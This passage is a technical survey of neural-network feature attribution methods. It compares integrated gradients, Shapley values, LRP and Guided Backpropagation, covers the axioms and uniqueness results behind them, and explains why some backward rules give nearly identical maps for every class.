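IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*

Here *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The score is the feature's change from baseline to input times the average slope along the path. For the saturated function above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which satisfies sensitivity. The formula uses only the function's gradients, which do not depend on the wiring. Software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the scores add up and to use more points if they don't.

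In the three-unit network with a baseline of zero, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) passes only through points where *a* is larger than *b*. The same units are active throughout and the gradient stays at (2, −4), so integrated gradients gives (6, −4), the same as gradient times input. A method that satisfies all three axioms therefore still gives *a* the puzzling score of 6. The score does match a real change in the output, which rises by 6 when *a* goes from 0 to 3 while *b* stays at zero.

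### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the rule starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a widely used family of methods for estimating these averages. One version fits a linear model, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

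In the small network, *a* and *b* can be added in two orders. If *a* goes first, it raises the output from 0 to 6, and *b* then lowers it to 2, so the changes are 6 for *a* and −4 for *b*. If *b* goes first, the output stays at 0, and *a* then raises it to 2, so the changes are 2 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The averages are (4, −2).

Integrated gradients gives (6, −4). Both pairs add up to 2, and both methods satisfy implementation invariance and dummy, so none of the axioms so far can choose between them. Each order in the Shapley calculation is also a walk from (0, 0) to (3, 1), along the edges of a rectangle rather than its diagonal. In this network, any walk that never turns back gives

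score of *a* = 6 − 4*c*, score of *b* = −4 + 4*c*

where *c*, between 0 and 1, is the amount by which *a* rises while it is still smaller than *b*. The straight line has *c* = 0. The walk that moves *b* first has *c* = 1, and the Shapley values lie halfway. Every pair from (6, −4) to (2, 0) is therefore a complete attribution of the same output, and *b* can be anything from a strong negative influence to no influence at all.

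Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Their example is the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller number along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half. Shrikumar and colleagues, however, had treated giving all the credit to *x*₁ as a fault in DeepLIFT.

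The methods also differ in how much computation they need. A picture of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in far too many orders to try them all. Shapley values for pixels therefore require sampling, and each sampled order takes 10,000 runs of the model. These runs also use patchworks of the picture and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that the patchworks could cause artefacts, since they may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The straight line has a milder form of this problem because it passes through dimmed copies of the picture.

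### Shifting the inputs and the logits

Implementation invariance applies to networks that receive the same inputs. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared networks that produce the same outputs from differently coded inputs. For example, the model 2*a* − *b* outputs 1 at (1, 1). If someone adds 1 to every input in the data, the model 2*a* − *b* − 1 gives the same output at (2, 2). The weights and the gradient are unchanged, but gradient times input doubles from (2, −1) to (4, −2), because it measures inputs from zero, and zero now represents what was −1 in the original data. The scores from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero double too. If the baseline moves to (1, 1) along with the data, they return to (2, −1).

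Kindermans and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits. They gave one network pixels coded from 0 to 1 and another pixels coded from −1 to 0, with its biases adjusted to match. Both were 98.3% accurate and made identical predictions. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced the same maps for both networks, but gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero did not. Integrated gradients did produce the same maps when the baseline was the darkest value in the dataset, because that value had shifted too. They then added a checkerboard pattern to every picture instead of a constant, and the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried. They also chose a shift to make gradient times input produce a hand-drawn cat as its map.

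Kindermans and colleagues proposed a new axiom, input invariance, but their experiment is less damaging to integrated gradients than it looks, because the formula is consistent as long as the baseline undergoes the same transformation as the data. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) calls this requirement affine scale invariance. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in the input, the baseline and the model must leave the scores unchanged. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement. The experiment does show the danger of using a zero baseline by default. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a bad baseline is harder to spot in audio or language, where it is difficult to inspect the map by eye. Passing their test is also weak evidence in a method's favour, since Guided Backpropagation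 passes it and still depends on how the network is wired.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a similar freedom at the output. A classifier converts its logits *f*ᵢ into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Adding the same amount *g*(*x*) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(*g*(*x*)) cancels. But it adds the gradient of *g* to each logit's gradient, and *g* can be any differentiable function. For example, if a two-class model with features *a* and *b* has logits 2*a* and *b*, adding 5*b* to both changes the first logit's gradient from (2, 0) to (2, 5). Judged by this gradient, *b* now looks more important than *a*, although it had no effect on that logit before and the probabilities are unchanged.

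*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After such an alteration, the heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image for almost any class, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

Whether this breaks implementation invariance depends on whether the model's output is taken to be the logits or the probabilities. The two classifiers compute different logits, so the gradients of those logits should differ, but they compute the same probabilities for every input. A user who cares about the classification can explain the probability or the difference between two logits, since *g* cancels in both. Many methods explain a single logit instead.

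The argument doesn't explain why the logit gradients of ordinary classifiers look sensible at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit doubles as a rough measure of how typical a picture is of its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical. They tested this by training some image classifiers to make that implicit measure match the real data more closely, and others to make it match less closely. The closer the match, the more structured and explanatory the gradients were. If they are right, a clear gradient map may show what the network associates with gazelles in general rather than what made it choose "gazelle" over "antelope".

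### Baseline, path and the meaning of "absent"

The baseline can reverse the sign of a score. With a baseline of (2, 2) instead of (0, 0), the small network's output rises from −4 at the baseline to 2 at the input, and integrated gradients gives (2, 4). The score of *b* changes from −4 to 4. Both scores are valid because increasing *b* lowers the output, so *b* = 1 lowers it compared with *b* = 0 and raises it compared with *b* = 2.

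Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and conveys no signal. An output near zero is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the map would contain traces of the microscope. A black image and random noise both meet the two conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred black partly because it may give cleaner edges in the map. For text they used a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any word.

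A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, as gradient times input does. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, list several remedies that other researchers have tried, such as averaging the results for a black and a white baseline or using many training pictures as baselines. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, so the method divides a different quantity among the pixels.

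Researchers have also changed the path. Integrated gradients often puts speckle on parts of an image unrelated to the object. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces some of this speckle to the straight-line path, which can cross regions where irrelevant pixels have steep slopes. These slopes tend to point the same way from one step to the next, so they accumulate instead of canceling. Guided integrated gradients avoids them by considering only the pixels that haven't reached their final values and, at each step, moving the 10% with the smallest slopes. The scores still add up to the change in the model's output, and the maps are visibly cleaner. However, the path now depends on the model, so the method no longer satisfies linearity, the axiom that the attributions of a weighted sum of two models should equal the weighted sum of their attributions.

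A straight path can also make the scores jump between nearly identical inputs. In the small network, the input (1.01, 1) gets scores of (2.02, −4) and the input (1, 1.01) gets (−2, 0), although the output moves only from −1.98 to −2. The straight lines to these inputs run on opposite sides of the boundary where *a* equals *b*, and the gradient differs between the two sides. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that such jumps can occur in ReLU networks but not in models whose gradient changes gradually. None of the axioms above forbids them. Shapley values stay close to (0, −2) on both sides of the boundary.

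For Shapley values, the designer must also choose what it means for a feature to be absent. The designer can set missing features to a single baseline, fill them in with values drawn from the data regardless of the features that are present, or draw only values consistent with the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey call the last two options marginal and conditional value functions and note that they agree only if the features are independent.

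Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, and a model uses only the centimetres. Under the marginal definition, inches get zero credit, as the dummy axiom requires. But computing this means running the model on impossible inputs, such as a person who is both 180 centimetres and 60 inches tall. Under the conditional definition, knowing the inches reveals the centimetres and therefore the output, so the two features share the credit equally even though the model never uses inches.

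Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey treats every attribution method as a bundle of such choices. It names five:

| Choice | What it settles | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated gradients, guided integrated gradients |
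| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity the backward pass distributes | LRP, DeepLIFT |

Their central claim is that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report theirs. They also think it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This view fits the choice of baseline, where (6, −4) and (2, 4) are answers to two sensible questions, better than it fits Guided Backpropagation, whose scores changed when the network was rewired. It is hard to think of a question about the learned function whose answer is (3, −3) in one wiring and (2, −4) in the other.

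### The uniqueness dispute

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms effectively determine the path. They claimed that path methods, which collect gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output, and a method preserves symmetry if symmetric features with the same value and the same baseline get the same score.

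Later work found gaps in both claims. The first rested on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that Friedman assumed costs never fall when someone demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for a neural network, whose output can fall as a feature rises. Without them, the axioms also allow paths that double back. For the product *x*₁*x*₂, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) could first go once around the unit square, moving *x*₁ before *x*₂ each time it leaves (0, 0). This would give *x*₁ a score of −1 and *x*₂ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but *x*₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

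Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the input. For models with continuous gradients, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly those that follow a path that never turns back, and weighted averages of those methods. In the small network, they give the pairs of scores from (6, −4) to (2, 0).

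*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) refuted the second claim. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value. It doesn't restrict a path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so a method could use straight lines whenever the axiom applies and curves whenever it doesn't. Lerma and Lucas constructed such a method, but they called it artificial and still recommended straight lines as the simplest choice.

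They also corrected the proof of completeness, which had assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Some functions meet that condition and still rise from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Ordinary networks avoid this problem because their slopes are bounded and integrate to the full change in output. But the path also has to avoid running along a kink. For max(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the gradient does not exist at any point on the straight line between them, so integrated gradients is undefined.

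Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four correct versions of the uniqueness claim. The first adds affine scale invariance to symmetry. Changing units can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input into all ones, provided every feature differs between the two, so the path must have the same shape in every case. Between all zeros and all ones, symmetry applies to every pair of features and forces them to move together, which gives a straight line. This version considers only methods that use a single path, so it excludes Shapley values from the start, because they average over many paths.

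The second version does exclude Shapley values, through an axiom called proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score must be proportional to its value. Suppose two people invest 1 and 3, and the payout equals the total but cannot exceed 3. Integrated gradients divides the payout into 0.75 and 2.25, in proportion to the investments. Shapley values divide it into 0.5 and 2.5. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom seems more natural for sharing money than for explaining models.

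The third version requires that if the output rises at least as steeply with one feature as with another everywhere between the baseline and the input, the first feature must score at least as much per unit of change. The fourth specifies the scores for products of powers and extends them to other functions. For *x*₁¹⁰⁰*x*₂ at (2, 2), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives *x*₁ 100/101 of the credit because it appears as a factor 100 times. Shapley values give each feature half, since the product is zero if either is missing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the first division equitable and the second naive, but someone who wants to know what happens when a feature is missing could reasonably hold the opposite view.

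The repaired theorems are sound, but each includes at least one condition that a supporter of Shapley values would reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and they present their axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is preferable.

*Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for integrated gradients in one such context, measuring how strongly the features in one layer of a network affect those in the next. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, and the axes used to describe it are often arbitrary, unlike the pixels of a picture. One can rotate the axes until the vector lies entirely along one of them. Apollo Research requires that this axis then receive all the credit, because the others are inactive. Among paths from zero to the vector that never turn back, only the straight line, which integrated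 gradients uses, stays on that axis.

This is a good reason to prefer the straight line inside a network if the path is a fixed curve that stays the same when someone rotates the axes. If the method instead draws a new path in the new coordinates, every path that never turns back meets the requirement, because the inactive features stay constant along it. The proof also relies on Friedman's theorem, so it needs the extra axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues identified.

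Apollo Research makes modest claims for the method, which the post's full title calls "decent", and has no principled way to choose the baseline. Zero and a layer's average activation are both candidates. But the network usually doesn't turn one layer's average into the next layer's average, so with averages as baselines the scores would not add up from layer to layer. A commenter on the post rejected completeness and doubted that any sensible method could provide it. An author replied that scores without some such constraint hardly seem to be attributions.

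### What a complete score cannot reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that inferring from a positive score that raising the feature a little would raise the output can be no better than random guessing. The result holds for a broad class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

A complete method's score for a feature doesn't show whether raising that feature slightly would increase or decrease the output. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the one-feature function *x*/2 rises steadily from 0 to 1, while 2*x* − 3 ReLU(*x* − 1) rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases, because it is the only feature and the output has risen by 1. But raising the feature slightly from 2 increases the first function and decreases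 the second.

With more features, a method could use the others to tell the two functions apart. The theorem's second condition rules this out. It is called linearity, although it is weaker than the axiom of that name. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the condition makes each feature's score depend only on that feature's function. Completeness then fixes the score as the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, or minus its average over the baselines if there are many. Someone constructing a counterexample can therefore choose any behaviour near the input and then change the function further away to get the desired score.

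The construction requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such bends, as ReLU networks are, and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. Under these conditions, no rule for turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts has a worst-case guarantee better than chance. In the worst case, a rule's rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1. A coin that lands on "yes" 70% of the time, whatever the truth, also reaches 1, with rates of 0.7 and 0.3.

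Choosing another path doesn't help, because every path gives the same scores for a sum of one-feature functions, and so do Shapley values with the same baseline. Changing the baseline only changes where the function has to bend. The result also applies to the search for spurious features, features that a model should not be using. The function ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 2, so the score at 2 is zero even though the output depends on *x* throughout that range.

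Integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, but its scores don't reliably show how the model behaves near the input. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem proves that models with misleading scores exist, but not how often training produces them. If a trained network happened to be nearly straight between the baseline and the input, its scores would be informative. For a truly linear model, dividing the score by the distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly.

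This limit doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. Wherever it exists, the gradient gives the correct direction for very small changes, but it offers no guarantee for larger ones because the function's slope may change just beyond the input. The most direct way around the limit is to run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating the task precisely, after which repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. An applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know whether a higher income would help should ask the lender to run the model with a higher income rather than rely on the income score.

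## Proofs that some backward rules ignore the model's decision

Two other lines of proof apply to fewer methods than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem but are more damaging to those methods. They concern modified backpropagation, which sends a score backwards through a network using rules that differ from the true gradient. Several of these rules produce almost the same map whichever class the user asks about.

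Researchers call such a map class-insensitive. Two classes can share a map if the network uses the same pixels for both. But in a photograph of a cat and a dog, one would expect the evidence for "cat" and for "dog" to lie in different places. A method that produces the same map for both can't show which animal the network responded to.

### Edges from a single random filter

Even the true gradient can draw an outline that has nothing to do with a class, as it does in the one-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed. If *a* is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

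Σₖ Σₗ *a*ᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ *w*ₖₗ

where *w* holds the filter's weights, and *k* and *l* run from −1 to 1. The pixel values do not appear in the formula. They matter only because they determine which nearby positions are active.

A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Suppose the brightness values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and the filter multiplies the left neighbour by −3, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by 1. At the six positions where the filter fits, its responses are −1, −1, 3, 7, −5 and −5, so only the two positions at the step are active. Adding up the weights that reach each pixel from those two positions gives the gradient:

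0, 0, −3, −2, 2, 1, 0, 0

The map marks only the step. Making the whole row ten times brighter would not change the map, because the same two positions would be active. But the map does depend on the filter. If all the filter's weights were positive, every position would be active and the map would be flat except near the ends of the row.

Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation also act like edge detectors on this network. They suggest only tentatively that a similar principle holds for stacked layers. But with hundreds of random filters and random output weights, neighbouring positions no longer count equally, and the gradient map becomes close to white noise. Guided Backpropagation still produces a recognisable picture.

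### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the input

A proof published in 2018 explains why. It starts with a network that has an input layer, a convolutional layer with many filters and a ReLU, and an output layer. All the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative.

A filter covers one patch of the picture at a time. To build the map, the backward pass adds up the filters at each patch, multiplying each one by the signal that reaches its unit. In this network, that signal is the output weight between the unit and the chosen class. The methods differ in what they include in the sum.

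| Method | Signals in the sum | Filters in the sum | Average over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All | Active ones | Zero |
| DeconvNet without pooling | Positive ones | All | Zero |
| Guided Backpropagation | Positive ones | Active ones | A copy of the patch's pattern |

With the gradient, each filter is as likely to contribute negatively as positively, so the contributions cancel on average. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals, which leaves roughly an average of the active filters.

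That average points in the direction of the patch. A filter is active if its product with the patch is positive. For example, a patch of two pixels with values 2 and 1 activates the filters (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). These lie at equal angles on either side of the patch, and their average is (0.8, 0.4), which has the same 2-to-1 ratio as the patch. In a random set, every active filter is as likely as its mirror image on the other side, so the parts perpendicular to the patch cancel in the average.

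Repeating this for every patch and putting each result back in its patch's position approximately reconstructs the image. The choice of class affects only the output weights, and their positive parts have the same average for every class, so the maps for any two classes are nearly identical.

The average does not preserve a patch's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The patch (4, 2) is twice as bright as (2, 1), but it activates the same filters, so the average is (0.8, 0.4) for both. At each pixel, the calculation gives the pixel's value times the sum of 1/length over all the patches that contain it. The researchers get a map proportional to the picture by assuming that all patches have the same length and ignoring the borders. Real photographs don't meet the first assumption, so the map should be a copy of the picture with less contrast between bright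 and dark regions.

The paper also credits Leon Sixt, who later worked on the z-plus rule, with pointing out an error in the proof. The mirror-image argument relies only on the symmetry of the random weights. The constant in front of the result doesn't matter, because rescaling the map for display removes it.

### Small filters, pooling and depth

An average over a few random filters can be far from the expected value. To keep the error below 0.1, the theorem requires about 1,000 filters of size 3 × 3 × 3 (3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels), each with 27 weights. The number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of weights in each one. A fully connected unit has a weight for every value in the picture, or 150,528 weights for a 224 × 224 colour picture, so the same accuracy would require more than five million units.

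This is why the effect appears in convolutional networks. Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable cat with 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels, but noise with 4,096 fully connected units. Even when the researchers shrank the picture to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 fully connected units, the result was worse than with a convolutional layer of 64 filters. Overlapping patches probably help too, since each pixel receives the average of several partly independent errors.

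DeconvNet ignores which units were active, so it sums over all the filters. Their average is zero, so it produced noise in the random network. With max pooling, DeconvNet puts each signal back at the position where that filter had its largest response. The filters whose signals reach a patch then match it better than they match its neighbours, so their average is no longer zero. Adding a max-pooling layer to the same network made the DeconvNet map recognisable but hardly changed the other two methods' maps. This fits DeconvNet's failure on Springenberg and colleagues' network without pooling.

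Adding layers doesn't make the explanation depend on the model's decision. In a deep random network, the signal reaching the first convolutional layer is a sum of many random terms, so it behaves approximately like another set of random output weights, and the same argument applies. In a random VGG-16, a standard classifier with 16 layers of weights, both Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced fine details of the input, while the gradient again gave noise.

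### What changes after training

Trained weights are not random, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, and the argument for trained networks is looser. It has two parts.

First, training restricts the filters to a small range of patterns. Many filters in the first layer detect edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and mostly disappears from the map. Higher layers remove further patches. The map becomes a partial copy of the picture, with much of the background missing. It looks like an explanation because the parts that remain often belong to an object.

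Second, the researchers compared the weights attached to different units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found very similar distributions. They infer that the modified backward pass produces almost the same picture for each unit. The final map is a weighted average of these pictures, and the class can change only the averaging weights, so the map looks nearly the same whichever class is chosen.

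The inference has a gap because two units can have the same mix of weights attached to different inputs, and their pictures would then differ. So for trained networks, the case for class insensitivity depends largely on experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers took 10,000 ImageNet images, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the maps for those two classes. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. The small distances are strong evidence against the two modified methods, but the large distance is weaker evidence for the gradient, because two maps of pure noise would also be far apart and the gradient map of the random network is close to pure noise.

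A second experiment used an adversarial example, a picture altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. The altered photograph still looked like a panda, but the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, so those two maps evidently reflected the picture rather than the network's answer.

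### Why z-plus maps converge

LRP's z-plus rule produces class-insensitive maps for a different reason, identified in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020). The shares of relevance that a layer's units pass down form a matrix with one column per unit. The rule counts only positive contributions, so no share is negative, and each column adds up to 1. The backward pass multiplies the relevance by one such matrix after another.

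Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs. The first unit divides its relevance between the inputs according to the column (0.7, 0.3), and the second according to the column (0.4, 0.6). One explanation starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and another with all of it on the second. If every layer has the same shares, the first unit's relevance changes from layer to layer as follows.

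| Layers passed | Start on the first unit | Start on the second unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.57247 | 0.57004 | 0.00243 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so after *k* layers it is 0.3 to the power *k*. After five layers the difference is about 0.002, so the two explanations would look identical on a screen even though they began with nothing in common.

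This happens because both columns are mixtures of the same two inputs. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with new mixtures that lie between the old ones, so the range of possible results keeps narrowing. In the limit, all the columns point in the same direction, which means the matrix has rank 1. Such a matrix returns the same pattern multiplied by some number, whatever relevance goes in at the top. Programs usually rescale a map before drawing it, which removes everything about that number except its sign.

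In a real network, the shares differ from layer to layer and depend on the picture. The layers nearest the picture determine the common pattern, so the map still contains information about the input and the early weights. It loses the contribution of the last layers, which distinguish between classes.

Sixt and colleagues proved this for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when their units share no inputs. If the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, relevance from the two starting points never mixes.

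The theorem requires normalised matrices with no negative entries, so conserving relevance does not cause the problem on its own. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that most existing LRP rules use normalised matrices, including the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions but can retain negative ones. A non-negative matrix whose columns add up to 1 describes a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Many such chains approach the same long-run distribution wherever they start, and z-plus relevance behaves in much the same way.

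### How far real networks converge

No network has infinitely many layers, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the effect matters in practice. Sixt and colleagues first simulated chains of random matrices with sizes taken from VGG-16. The non-negative chains converged exponentially and reached a single direction, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications. Chains with some negative entries also converged if the negative part had a small enough weight.

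They then measured convergence in real networks. At a chosen layer, they replaced the relevance with random numbers, ran the backward pass, and repeated this with other random numbers. At each lower layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity rises to 1, what happened above the chosen layer no longer affects the direction of the result.

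The measurements covered 200 ImageNet pictures with five random vectors each, on VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all the modified rules except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which for these purposes is the gradient times the input. Even in a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median similarity for the z-plus rule differed from 1 by less than a millionth.

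In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the similarity separately at each position. A value of 0.99 therefore means that the mix of channels at a position hardly depends on the starting vector. The amount of relevance can still vary between positions, which matters for the mixed rules discussed below.

Several rules that the theorem does not cover also converged in tests on particular networks. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1 converged even though it allows negative entries. With α = 5 and β = −4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. PatternAttribution, which estimates from data which part of a unit's input is signal and which is noise, also converged. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge, and they tested only one set of estimated patterns.

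In a photograph containing a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z-plus maps of VGG-16 for the two animals looked identical. Sixt and colleagues scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and found that the L1 norm of the difference between them was 0.000371. They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. Converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

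Sixt and colleagues offer several reasons why few people had noticed the fault. When an explanation looks unreasonable, people can easily blame the network. Standard image datasets also label each picture with one object, so researchers seldom have a reason to ask about a second class. In some applications, the fault may do little harm. In brain scans, for example, local features may be enough to recognise Alzheimer's disease, and the disease affects the whole brain, so a map has little conflicting evidence to separate.

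### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT keeps separate totals of positive and negative relevance. When a signal passes through a negative weight, some relevance moves from one total to the other. Because the two totals keep influencing each other, the map can continue to depend on later layers.

Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by changing DeepLIFT so that the positive and negative totals no longer mixed and each had its own chain of matrices. The matrices in the positive chain are non-negative, and in the negative chain the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative, so both chains should converge. The altered method did converge, as quickly as the z-plus rule. This is good evidence because they changed the one step that is important according to the theory.

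The theorem gives conditions under which a chain must converge, but it doesn't rule out convergence when those conditions aren't met. It therefore doesn't follow that negative entries guarantee a faithful map.

### Mixed rules

LRP's designers and other researchers had seen class-insensitive maps before the proof. A common remedy is to use different rules in different layers, such as the basic rule in the final fully connected layers and the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers below them. Sarpong and Commey describe such combinations as empirically more faithful than any single rule.

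Sixt and colleagues agree that maps from the mixed rule respond to the class on VGG-16, but they found that convergence starts again as soon as the z-plus layers begin. The upper layers determine how much relevance each position in the last convolutional layer receives, and below that the z-plus rule fills in the detail in nearly the same way for every class. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the class affects how bright each cell of an 8 × 8 grid is, but not which lines or textures stand out within a cell. The map is still useful for locating an object, much as Grad-CAM's coarse map is, but its fine detail gives a false impression of precision.

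How well the remedy works depends on the architecture. It failed on ResNet-50, which averages over all positions just before its output, so the backward pass sends the same vector to every position. The last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

Another remedy subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the results for different classes look more different, but if the two maps were almost the same before subtraction, rescaling has magnified a small difference. A related method introduces negative entries at the last fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues expect its maps to become insensitive to the class again if the network has more fully connected layers below that one.

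### What deep Taylor decomposition permits

Deep Taylor decomposition had seemed to justify the z-plus rule by deriving it from root points, which are nearby inputs where a neuron's value is zero. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) asked how a rule derived from theory could ignore the model's decision, and found that the theory allows almost any rule.

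The argument has two cases. If the root points stay the same when the input moves slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root, a version of gradient times input. If the root points move with the input, the relevance formula includes the rate at which they move. The theory places almost no limit on that rate, so a designer can obtain any explanation by choosing suitable root points.

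A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where its gradient is constant. The derivation also requires the root point to lie in the same region as the input, because it uses the gradient at the root point as if it applied all the way to the input. The standard rules do not enforce this. Sixt and Landgraf tested the condition on a small random network with 1,000 inputs. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was identical at the root point and the input, so moving between them could not account for the output.

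The network was untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about networks in use. But one counterexample refutes a claim that the derivation always holds. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have many more regions.

### Replies from LRP's designers

One reply came from a benchmark in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), co-written by Wojciech Samek, one of LRP's designers. The benchmark uses computer-generated scenes and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", for which the correct map should highlight the sphere. The z-plus maps matched the target objects closely, and a later version of the paper suggested that convergence might become a serious problem only in networks with very many layers.

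Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 z-plus maps. When they changed the question, the map highlighted other objects. When they kept the question but computed the map for a wrong answer, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", the map did not visibly change.

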